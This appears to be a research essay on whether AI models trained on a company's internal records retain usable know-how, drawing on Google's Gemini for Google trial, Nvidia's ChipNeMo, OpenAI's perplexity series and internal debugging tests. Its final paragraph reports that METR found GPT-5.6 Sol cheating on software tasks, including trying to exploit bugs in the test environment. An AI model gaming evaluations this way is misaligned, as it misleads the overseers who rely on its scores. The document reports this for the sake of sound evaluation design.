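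These changes are relative, and the team published no underlying rates. If half of the accepted code survived under ordinary Gemini, for example, about 58% would survive under Gemini for Google. The team's May paper describes survival as the share of accepted code that remains in final submissions. The Japanese technology writer 山下 (2026), in *Googleの社内専用コーディングAI「GfG」、その全容 Geminiに社内データ1兆トークン学習させ開発 所要時間半減の業務も*, covers the version published in October and gives a stricter definition, the share of AI-written lines that nobody has modified after 14 days. The result is more impressive under that definition, because it means the code remained unchanged after colleagues had begun to work with it.

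Random assignment and the large number of developers make it unlikely that the differences came from chance or from better engineers choosing the better model. The blinding was weaker, since developers with ordinary Gemini complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get Gemini for Google back. Many of them had evidently been using it already, so the trial took away a familiar tool. Their annoyance could have made them use the agent less, which would exaggerate the difference in submitted changes. Any who got around the experiment while Google still counted them in the ordinary group would have made the difference look smaller.

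One complaint was that ordinary Gemini needed significantly more turns to get Google's build rules and imports right. Build rules specify how to assemble a program, and imports specify which other code it uses. The model presumably had to learn both, as an engineer new to Google would.

The gains were smaller on tests outside the trial. Gemini for Google scored 1.05 times as high as ordinary Gemini on one internal set of software tasks, 1.04 times as high on an internal test of code changes, and 1.05 times as high on SWE-bench Verified, which uses public software. The internal tests should have shown a larger gain than the public one if the benefit came mainly from knowing Google's systems, but they did not. The internal questions may already have included most of the Google code needed to answer them, or the benefit may have come from extensive practice at editing code. The largest gain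 was on a public test that requires changes in the form of search-and-replace blocks. The model scored 1.13 times as high there, which the team attributes to training on code reviews, but only 0.94 times as high as ordinary Gemini when the same test required a different format.

The trial's larger figures are consistent with these results because the two measure different things. A model that gets an import right the first time saves a developer a whole exchange, but this may raise its score little or not at all on a test that supplies the imports.

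The model did somewhat worse than its base model on difficult questions outside programming. Its relative score was 0.84 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and 0.94 on a test of olympiad mathematics. It scored between 0.96 and 1.04 on four other tests of mathematics, reasoning and images. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* treats these differences as marginal and concludes that the model kept the base model's fundamental intelligence. That is fair for most of the tests, but a 16% drop on the hardest expert questions is substantial if it is real. The team gave no margins of error, so some of the drop may be noise. A lab that wanted help with frontier training would need the model to reason well about unfamiliar problems, so this loss might matter more to such a lab than to Google's programmers.

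Google has used the model for some very large jobs. In its advertising systems, engineers had to replace 32-bit identification numbers with 64-bit ones before the shorter numbers ran out. Google estimates that AI halved the time this took, and AI wrote 80% of the code changes that engineers submitted. In another project, Google converted 5,359 old test files in three months, and engineers committed about 87% of the AI's code unchanged. A system that searches for inefficient code has produced more than 6,400 changes, which Google estimates save about 500,000 processor cores per quarter. Google's estimate of time saved compares AI with manual work, and in none of these projects did it compare Gemini for Google with ordinary Gemini. The results show that a company can rely on such a model, but not how much of the model's usefulness comes from the internal records.

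A newer general model can also overtake an older specialized one. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google was giving more of its engineers access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while keeping Gemini as its main coding model. Anthropic presumably never had a trillion tokens of Google's records. If Google's engineers still want Claude, knowledge of the company is only part of what makes a coding model useful to them.

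### Would retrieval have done as well?

The team considered a numerical comparison with retrieval out of scope. It said retrieval gives mixed results, depending on how well the software finds the right documents and presents them to the model. Ordinary Gemini must have seen some internal code during the trial, because its agent was editing Google's files. But the team didn't test how much of the gap between ordinary Gemini and the trained model would close if ordinary Gemini had a well-built search of Google's documentation and review history. If retrieval closed most of it, a lab preparing for a pause could get much the same benefit from an archive and any capable model.

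Nvidia made this comparison on a small scale. Its chip designers wrote 88 questions from internal documents, and human judges scored the answers on a seven-point scale. Retrieval alone raised the score of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by 2.05 points. Without retrieval, Nvidia's ChipNeMo, a model of the same size trained on the company's records, scored 3.31 points higher than Llama 2. When both models had retrieval, ChipNeMo was still 1.81 points ahead. Retrieval therefore added only 0.55 points to ChipNeMo's score, so training on the records had removed most of the benefit of retrieval.

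Some of ChipNeMo's lead came from its different chat training, which included examples written by Nvidia's own experts. Llama 2 is also very weak by current standards, and a current model would probably make better use of the documents it retrieved. But Liu and colleagues found that retrieval struggled with questions that didn't match a particular passage or that needed context from outside it, and this limitation may persist. They considered such questions more typical of what engineers really ask.

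Nvidia also tested directly whether its model had learned facts about the company. On 94 multiple-choice questions about internal designs, training raised the largest model's score from 52.3% to 76.6%. GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, scored 58.4%. When asked for short scripts for a programming tool that exists only inside Nvidia, GPT-4 and Llama 2 almost always failed, while ChipNeMo did far better. A model can't infer a private tool's commands from general ability, so this is good evidence that ChipNeMo's weights had stored them.

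Google published nothing comparable. Its team monitored training with expert-checked questions and answers about code but did not report separate scores for them. Neither company tested recall of undocumented facts, the kind that a team loses when an experienced member leaves. Such a test would need questions whose answers are in no document but can be inferred from years of logs, such as which of two similar alerts engineers have learned to ignore. An improvement in coding shows that a model has absorbed patterns, but it doesn't measure how much particular detail the model has memorized.

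Google's secrecy hints indirectly at what the company thinks such a model contains. Two outlets that covered The Information's report on Google's newer internally trained coding models gave different reasons why Google won't release them. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* cites the difference between Google's code and the public code that coding models usually learn from. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* cites the trade secrets in the models. The first reason would make the models less useful to outsiders. Only the second implies that releasing them would be dangerous because someone with the weights could extract Google's secrets. Both articles rely on the same anonymous sources, so they can't settle the matter.

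### Gemini's own training code

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* never states that the training data included the code Google uses to train Gemini. Even if the main repository holds that code, Google may have left it out of the training data because of the strict rules that the team says govern internal data. The descriptions of the six kinds of record mention builds, tests, reviews and production services, but not experiment logs, loss charts or post-mortems of training runs.

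The team tested the model on changing, completing and explaining code, writing tests, repairing builds and making programs faster. None of these tasks required it to configure a training run or diagnose one that had gone wrong. The team also left out general help with debugging, which it lists among the other possible uses of a custom model. So the strong results in the trial are evidence about Google's build rules and libraries, and frontier training could be much harder to learn from records.

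According to The Decoder, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that a sophisticated coding agent, together with AI that can handle mathematics and experiments, could eventually automate much of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Of these abilities, the Gemini for Google trial measured only coding.

By November 2026, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu was crediting AI with a major part in the lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, but doesn't identify the models. They could be descendants of Gemini for Google, ordinary Gemini models or something else. Whichever they are, Google already post-trains on logs of staff working with AI, so it could add its scientists' debugging sessions to the next internal model's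 training data with little change to its method.

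## What a model's weights retain from company records

Nvidia's chip-design model could write scripts for a tool that existed only inside the company, so weights can hold private information. But engineers used that tool routinely, and its commands must have appeared in the records many times, whereas much training know-how concerns things that happened once.

Suppose a lab's training run diverged soon after every restart, meaning its loss climbed and did not recover. One engineer fixed this by keeping the learning rate at a tenth of its normal value for the first 300 steps after each restart. The engineer put this setting in the run's configuration file and told a colleague in a chat message that it had worked, but nobody added it to the lab's documentation. Two years later, the lab trains a model on its records. Whether the model "holds" the setting depends on what "holds" means.

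### Three senses of holding a fact

The model might be able to reproduce the text, completing the chat message with "300 steps" when given the first half. This ability matters to a lab that fears someone will extract its secrets, but it is a poor test of usefulness, because a model can complete a message and still fail to mention the setting when someone describes the failure. It is also an unreliable test of memory. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can coerce a model into producing almost any string, and that a model can add two numbers correctly without ever having seen the sum.

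A model could also answer questions using a training setting from a company message, even if it can't repeat a word of the message. If an engineer explained that a run diverges after each restart and asked what to try, the model might suggest a low learning rate for the first few hundred steps. For a team restarting after a pause, that suggestion would usually be more useful than a quotation.

Finally, a model might infer the setting without having seen it. If a restart damages the optimizer's running averages, the first few updates can be too large. A capable general model could work this out from public research and suggest a lower learning rate, but it probably wouldn't arrive at exactly 300 steps, which the engineer found by trial and error on one run. If the lab had deleted both the chat message and the configuration file before training, the model could only infer the answer.

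A correct answer doesn't show whether the model learned it from the records or worked it out using general ability. One way to check is to ask the same question of a similar model that never saw the records. If both models suggest a lower learning rate but only the internal model gives 300 steps, the number came from the records, and general ability could have produced the suggestion to lower the rate.

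### Measuring memorization in bits

Morris and colleagues turn this comparison into a measurement. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text with the model's help. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. To find how much a model has memorized of a text *x*, they compare it with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts:

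$$\text{memorized bits} = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives "300" a probability of 1/64 at the right place in the engineer's message, so encoding the token takes six bits. The internal model gives it 1/2, which takes one bit, so the internal model has memorized five bits. If both models gave it the same probability, the measured memorization would be zero, however high that probability was.

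The result depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on a much wider set of data that included the text in question. A lab would more naturally use its general model from just before the internal training. The result would then include everything the internal training had taught, such as the company's naming habits and the contents of particular messages.

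Morris and colleagues measured the total capacity of small models by training them on random strings. Each token was independent of the others, so the models could predict the strings better only by memorizing them. They increased the amount of data until the number of memorized bits stopped rising. The limit was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83, so most of the space a weight takes up on disk does not hold memorized text.

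That figure does not hold for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels instead of random strings, and its 96 training runs gave about 0.78 bits per parameter. The paper reports this as the amount the models stored in those runs, not as the most they could store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) produced an estimate between the two figures by training models on invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*. Their models stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when they saw it 100 times.

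In Morris and colleagues' experiments, models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity. When trained on more text than they could memorize, they retained less about each passage and learned more of what the passages had in common. A lab's model might similarly learn from thousands of incidents that runs are often unstable after a restart, but not retain the 300 steps that fixed one incident.

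### How much of the model would the records fill?

These estimates allow a rough comparison between a large set of company records and a large model. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. The records contain one trillion tokens, about as many as Google used.
2. Each token carries one bit of unpredictable content on average, meaning content that a good general model could not have predicted.
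3. The model has one trillion parameters.
4. Each parameter can store 3.6 bits, as in the small models trained on random strings.
5. Documentation makes up 5% of the records, as in Google's sample mixture, and is as unpredictable as the rest.

The records then contain one trillion bits, and the model can hold 3.6 trillion:

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 1}{10^{12} \times 3.6} \approx 28\%$$

The documentation alone would need about 1.4% of the capacity. The fourth assumption is the least certain, because the largest model in the published table of capacity measurements has 6.86 million parameters, and a model with one trillion parameters is about 146,000 times as large. The other two storage estimates give very different shares.

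| Storage per parameter | Basis of the estimate | Share needed for all records | Share needed for documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits | Random strings, Morris and colleagues | 28% | 1.4% |
| 2 bits | Invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.78 bits | Random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 128% | 6.4% |

On the lowest estimate, the full records would not fit even in an otherwise empty model. The documentation would fit on any of them.

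But the model shares its capacity among everything it trains on, and the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. If that text also carried one bit per token, it would contain more than four times the 3.6 trillion bits of capacity. With the company's records added, a model that kept an equal fraction of everything would keep about 22% of each document's unpredictable content. Real training does not divide capacity equally, so the model would keep much more of some documents and much less of others.

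A trillion-parameter model probably has enough capacity to store the records most relevant to frontier training. Suppose a lab has 100,000 post-mortems of 2,000 tokens each, which is probably a high estimate. At one bit per token, they contain 200 million bits, or less than 0.006% of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. The model could hold nearly every detail of them, but whether it does depends on how the lab trains it.

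### Why one chat message is easy to lose

Repetition strongly affects what a model retains, as the invented biographies show. The engineer's chat message occurs once in the records, while the configuration file may occur hundreds of times, because teams often start a new run by copying the settings of the last successful one. So the model could easily learn that the lab holds the learning rate down for 300 steps after a restart without learning that this once stopped a run from diverging. It would then give the setting to someone who asked for a standard configuration, but might not give it to someone who asked how to rescue a diverging run.

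A larger model has more room for facts that appear rarely. Training a model of the same size on more text leaves less capacity for each passage. Morris and colleagues also predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average passage was included. An inspector with access only to a model might therefore be unable to tell whether a lab had trained it on a particular incident log.

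The order of training affects retention too. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about fictional subjects into a model's training and tracked the probability it gave to the facts in them. The probability rose each time the model trained on a passage, then lost part of the gain as training continued on other text. A model could therefore retain almost nothing from a message that appeared once, early in a long run. If the lab puts its records near the end, there is less later text to overwrite them, though Google's first attempt shows how much general ability the model can lose as a result.

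Wording can make a stored fact hard to retrieve. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about invented people, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The models could name the piece when asked about the person, but could not name the person when asked who composed the piece. The effect also appeared with real celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

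Engineers' messages often give the remedy before the symptom, as in "The 300-step hold fixed the divergence," but a person with a failing run starts with the symptom. A model that has only learned to go from the remedy to the symptom may not help that person, even if it could reproduce the whole message. Berglund and colleagues found no such problem when the statement was in the model's input, so a retrieval system that found the message could use it in either direction.

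A lab might try to solve this by fine-tuning a finished model on written questions and answers about its records, but this could make the model less reliable. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports that models learned facts that were new to them more slowly than facts they already knew. As they learned the new facts, they gave more wrong answers to other questions they had previously been able to answer. This is probably because fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. A training team's assistant could then confidently recommend a setting that nobody ever used.

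A more promising method is to expand the source text before training. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) starts with a collection of about one million tokens, far too little for ordinary continued training. Software called EntiGraph picks out the people, objects and ideas in the documents, and a language model then writes new passages about how they are connected. For the engineer's message, these might cover how the restarts relate to the learning rate, the setting to the cluster, and the symptom to the remedy. Because the passages present each fact from several angles, they should also reduce the reversal problem.

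When the models answered questions about the documents without looking anything up, their scores kept improving as the synthetic training text grew to 455 million tokens. Training on the original documents alone produced no such steady gain, and paraphrasing them stopped helping early. Variety of connections evidently mattered more than repetition. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the method, reports that training on the full synthetic set provided 80% of the accuracy gain a model got from having the source documents available when it answered. A lab that can still consult its documents would therefore do better to keep them. *Synthetic continued pretraining* also found that synthetic training and access to the documents complement each other.

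Applying the method to all of a company's documentation would be very expensive. Expanding the 50 billion tokens of documentation in the calculation above at the same rate would produce about 23 trillion tokens, more than K2-Horizon's entire pretraining text. Ten million tokens of carefully chosen post-mortems would become only 4.6 billion. A lab could easily afford that, but someone would first have to decide which post-mortems to include, and the engineer's setting would still be missing because it was never in a post-mortem.

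### What OpenAI's log-perplexity series measures

In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models (models as they stand after pretraining) on a sample of internal code that the company holds out of training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99, and by 2026 the score had fallen below 0.8. Cotra and Denain, whose analysis the evaluation organization METR published, fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The measure tracks how well successive models predict one company's private records, and OpenAI has proposed it as a basis for limits on development.

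Raschka reads the scores as the loss described in the "chocolate" example, in natural-log units. On that reading, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.8 means about 45%. Dividing by 0.693 converts the scores to 1.43 and 1.15 bits per token.

It is reasonable to assume one bit of unpredictable content per token, at least for code. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is almost exactly one bit. Some of what remains must be impossible to predict, such as an engineer's arbitrary choice between two equally good names, but nobody knows how much. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown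 floor among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges.

Scores per token also depend on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If one model splits a file into 250 tokens and its loss is 1.0 per token, its total loss is 250. A second model that predicts the file equally well but splits it into 300 tokens scores 0.83 per token, an apparent improvement nearly as large as OpenAI's since GPT-3.5. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their per-token scores.

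The same problem could affect OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to need fewer tokens, so without a correction, later models would look slightly worse than they were. This could flatten the early part of the curve, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the change. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

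Anthropic published its own loss curve in its December reply. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan says each lab uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan also stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, though it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pretraining loss omits what a model learns in post-training, which can be a lot. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss series also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far better model released almost three years later. A base-model score for an internal model would likewise miss anything the company taught it after pretraining. Google put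 its logs of employees working with AI into post-training, so a chart like OpenAI's would not reflect them.

### Does better prediction mean stored know-how?

OpenAI's newer base models predict its private code better than its older ones did. This may be because they are better at predicting text in general, trained on more code, or trained on other OpenAI code that resembles the code being predicted. Only the last explanation would involve storing the company's own records.

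Holding the sample out of training prevents a model from memorizing those files, unless copies remain in the training data. The model could still be trained on neighboring files, which would make the sample easier to predict. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trains on them.

*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models scored better on common tests when the word frequencies in their training data were closer to those in the test. Those tests were public, not private code, but the finding suggests that a model could score better on OpenAI's sample merely by learning the company's vocabulary. Knowing the names of a company's functions is a kind of company knowledge, though it would not help anyone fix a failing training run.

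The amount of code in the training data is a more ordinary possibility. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They estimate that better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and that better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They declined to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset because the models had trained on different data. OpenAI's series compares models in that way across four years in which its training data surely changed.

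In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the focus on code matters much. He scored the base versions of 19 models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on recent code, web text and a mixture of other material. All of this material dated from after the models' training data ended, and he adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The models that predicted code well also tended to predict the other material well, and his main results barely changed when he swapped one kind of text for another. That supports the view that loss on code mostly reflects general ability. However, scores on individual datasets agreed less closely, and he could not have detected an advantage on a lab's own code because none of his data came from inside the companies that built the models.

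The timing of the 2026 acceleration also has an explanation that requires no internal data. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Its models would then have benefited almost at once from two years of research and the computing power that had built up in the meantime. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. gw is reconstructing events from outside the company and does not claim to be certain, but the explanation fits the date of the acceleration well.

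General improvement is therefore the most likely main cause of the fall, with changes in the training data also contributing. Training on related internal code may have added to it, but we can't tell from the published scores by how much. A direct test would be to score the same 13 models on private code from a company whose records OpenAI has never had. If the scores fell just as far, we would have little reason to suspect internal training, whereas a much smaller fall would mean that OpenAI's models had learned something particular to OpenAI.

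It would also help to score a model separately on code, incident logs and staff chats, before and after training on internal records. A single average over a mixed collection can hide large differences, which is why *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures how well models fit 546 separate domains of text. An improvement on unseen incident logs would be more interesting than one on code, since predicting the next entry in a log sometimes requires knowing what tends to go wrong.

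Rare facts would barely change any such average. In the earlier example, internal training raised the probability of "300" from 1/64 to 1/2, a gain of five bits. Averaged over a file of 10,000 tokens, that gain lowers the log-perplexity by about 0.00035, far too little to see on OpenAI's chart, even if the setting is the most valuable information in the file. To find out whether a model has retained the setting in a usable form, a lab would have to describe the failing run to the model and see what it recommends.

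## Whether models can use a lab's records to diagnose failures

Suppose the loss climbs soon after a lab restarts a training run. A model trained on the lab's records recommends the engineer's old fix, a low learning rate for the first 300 steps. But this time the cause is the program that feeds text to the run, not the optimizer. The program has shuffled its files badly and is sending a long stretch of unusually difficult text. The team applies the fix, the loss climbs again at the same point, and the lab has wasted a day of expensive computing.

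Diagnosis asks more of a model than recall does, because the model has to work out which past failure the new one resembles and notice when the resemblance is superficial. An experienced engineer would check the loss on separate test text, which stayed steady when poor shuffling upset Marin's run. Say that 80% of the lab's past cases came from the optimizer and 20% from the data, and that the test loss stayed steady in 10% of the optimizer cases and 90% of the data cases. If it is steady now, the probability that the data is responsible is

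$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

After one easy check, the usual cause is less likely than the alternative. A model could get every number in this calculation from the lab's records, but only by combining evidence from many incidents. The numbers might also be skewed, because people document dramatic failures more reliably than dull ones.

### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

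OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test of whether models can diagnose 20 research and engineering problems that the company itself encountered. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs and product launches. The test is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve.

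The model works in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the relevant code, logs and experiment data from the time. It has to explain what went wrong, which might be an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug. OpenAI reports the results as pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. The card includes no sample question and no description of who or what grades the answers.

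Scores were very low. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a top score of 8.33%, from GPT-5.2-Codex. In April, the best of three models was GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5.8%. OpenAI's written summary gives only that top score, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, puts the new GPT-5.5 at 1.7%. OpenAI dropped the test in July, when it released GPT-5.6, because a review had found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions. It did not bring the test back for GPT-6 Astra in September, so neither model has a published score.

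The apparent decline from 8.33% to 1.7% means little because it amounts to only about one and a third problems out of 20. Each problem is worth 5%, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts at each one to get a score of 1.7%. With six attempts per problem, for example, the three scores would correspond to ten, seven and two correct answers out of 120.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many problems were unsolvable, or why. One possible reason is that the model had only what was in the container, while the original teams could presumably launch new runs, inspect the machines and question colleagues. If so, the model failed those problems because it lacked the teams' working environment. But unsolvable problems probably don't account for the whole result. GPT-5.2-Codex's score is equivalent to solving 1.7 of the 20 problems, which would be a 50% success rate on the solvable ones only if just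 three or four of the 20 were solvable.

A more important limitation is that OpenAI-Proof Q&A includes only problems that occupied a team for more than a day. It leaves out faults that a team fixed in an afternoon, which are probably much more common. A model that could handle those would help a new team restarting after a pause, even if it failed every question in the test. The problems in the test also probably have no obvious precedent in the lab's records, or someone would have found it. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can apply lessons that a lab has already learned.

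It is also unclear whether the models had been trained on OpenAI's records. If they had not, their scores show what general ability can achieve with the evidence about each failure provided in the container. If they had, the scores are more discouraging, because the training data could have included post-mortems of these same problems.

Models did much better when someone told them what to change. In another OpenAI test, Monorepo-Bench, a model has to make a change to a large internal code repository from a written description. Hidden tests then check the result. By July scores were nearing the maximum, which was one reason OpenAI replaced its older tests. GPT-5.5 could therefore do a lot of useful work in private code, even though it almost always failed to explain OpenAI's hardest problems. Google's blind trial of its internal model mostly measured the first of these abilities.

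### OpenAI's research debugging test

OpenAI's second, easier set of real failures, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, uses 41 bugs that arose in the company's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model being tested must rediscover a misbehaving model or a faulty training environment without hints about what to look for.

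| Model | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Research debugging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | No figure given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | No figure given |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 1.7% | 50.5% (median) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Test dropped | Higher than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Test dropped | 78.05% |

A model's score can depend heavily on which failures a lab picks. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on one test built from OpenAI's own failures and 1.7% on the other. In a separate analysis of the debugging test, OpenAI passed any answer that would have unblocked the researcher, even a partial explanation. The model was still less reliable on the bugs that had taken people longest.

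GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the improvement to a better ability to search large codebases, inspect experiments and identify likely causes. It also places the result below the company's indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level OpenAI defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level and GPT-6.2 Sol had not.

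If OpenAI didn't train these models on its incident records, general ability alone raised the debugging score by about 28 points in five months. A model without those records is like a mid-career engineer in their first week at a new lab, who can reason well about a broken run but doesn't know what happened there last year. As general models improve, fewer faults will need the lab's history to diagnose. Those that still do would include faults that depend on arbitrary facts, such as the 300-step setting.

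Models may also gain some of what looks like expert judgment as their general ability improves. In April, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's main weakness in finding and exploiting security flaws was deciding which leads "merited deep investment". Marin's team faced a similar decision when it had several explanations for its loss spikes and could test only one or two at a time. By September, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Security research differs from training models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

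None of these results comes from a frontier training run in progress. The closest is OpenAI's NanoGPT test, which gives a model one processor and asks it to speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the share of the original training time that it removes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the task doesn't show an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". A mistake on one processor wastes little computing time and the model can try again, but each wrong diagnosis on a frontier run can idle thousands of processors.

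### Training and retrieval in cloud incidents

Cloud companies have more data on failures than AI labs do, because they run thousands of services and every day some of them break. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents Using Large Language Models* (Ahmed et al., 2023) used more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft. Each model predicted the cause and remedy from the title and summary that an engineer had written when opening the incident.

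Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on past incidents increased the similarity between its wording and what engineers eventually recorded by 45.5% for causes and 131.3% for remedies. More than 70% of the engineers who rated the recommendations gave them at least three out of five for usefulness. However, similarity of wording is a weak measure of diagnosis, because opposite statements such as "the disk was full" and "the disk was not full" share nearly all their words.

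A year later another Microsoft team got better results without changing the model's weights. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents Using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew on 100,000 incidents. Their software found past incidents similar to the new one and added them to GPT-4's input. This method did 24.8% better on average than a fine-tuned GPT-3 and 49.7% better than a model given no past incidents. Incident owners also rated its answers 43.5% higher for correctness than the fine-tuned model's.

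This is evidence for retrieval, but GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3, which must explain part of retrieval's lead over fine-tuning. The study doesn't show how a fine-tuned GPT-4 would have performed. The comparison of results with and without past incidents is cleaner, and suggests that the incidents themselves helped.

When part of Meta's website breaks, any of thousands of recent code changes could be responsible. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes how the company narrows them down. Simple rules first reduce the changes to a few hundred. A small Llama 2 model then compares these in batches of up to 20 and keeps the most likely causes, repeating until five remain. Meta had trained the model on internal documentation and code, and then on about 5,000 examples based on past investigations.

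Meta tested the system on past investigations, using only the information available when each one began, and it reached 42% accuracy. Picking five changes at random from 250 would include the one responsible 2% of the time. Meta published a single figure for the whole system, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the rules and how much from training. The task is also narrower than diagnosing a training run, because Meta's model chose from a list of code changes, whereas a loss spike may come from the data, the hardware or a setting that nobody has changed in months.

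The Microsoft models also had the help of an engineer's summary of the symptoms. *OpenRCA* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave models the raw measurements and logs, more than 68 gigabytes, from 335 failures in three business software systems. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 with software designed for the task, solved 11.34% of the failures. That model is now old and had not been trained on those systems' records, so the result is better evidence of how hard raw logs are to use than of what current models can do.

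Retrieval suits cloud incidents because a service often fails repeatedly in the same way, so the most similar old incident is likely to have the same cause. It may suit training failures less well, because a rising loss looks much the same whether the optimizer, the data or the hardware is responsible. In the example at the start of this section, a search for similar symptoms would mostly return incidents caused by the optimizer. A model trained on all the incidents might have learned that the test loss distinguishes between the causes. That would be an advantage of training over retrieval, but none of these studies tested it. A capable model with a good search tool might also reach the same conclusion by reading 50 old incidents.

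### The missing experiment

The most informative experiment would compare the same model with and without training on the lab's records, but no frontier lab is known to have published one. The lab would train one copy of the model on everything it had recorded before a cutoff date. It would give a second copy the same amount of extra training on public text and code, so that a difference between them could not come merely from more training. It would then ask both copies to diagnose training failures from after the cutoff, using only the evidence available when each failure triggered an alarm.

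Each copy should try to diagnose each failure twice, once with a search tool for the old records and once without. The resulting four conditions would test different things.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy not trained on the records** | How far does general ability go? | How much does an archive add? |
| **Copy trained on the records** | How much do the weights add? | Does training still help when the archive is available? |

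The cutoff date matters because a model trained on a failure's post-mortem could pass by remembering it. The lab would also have to remove later versions of the code from the container, or the model could look up the fix. Cheating is a practical concern. According to OpenAI's summary of the evaluation, METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, including attempts to exploit bugs in the test environment, that it did not consider the score a robust measure.

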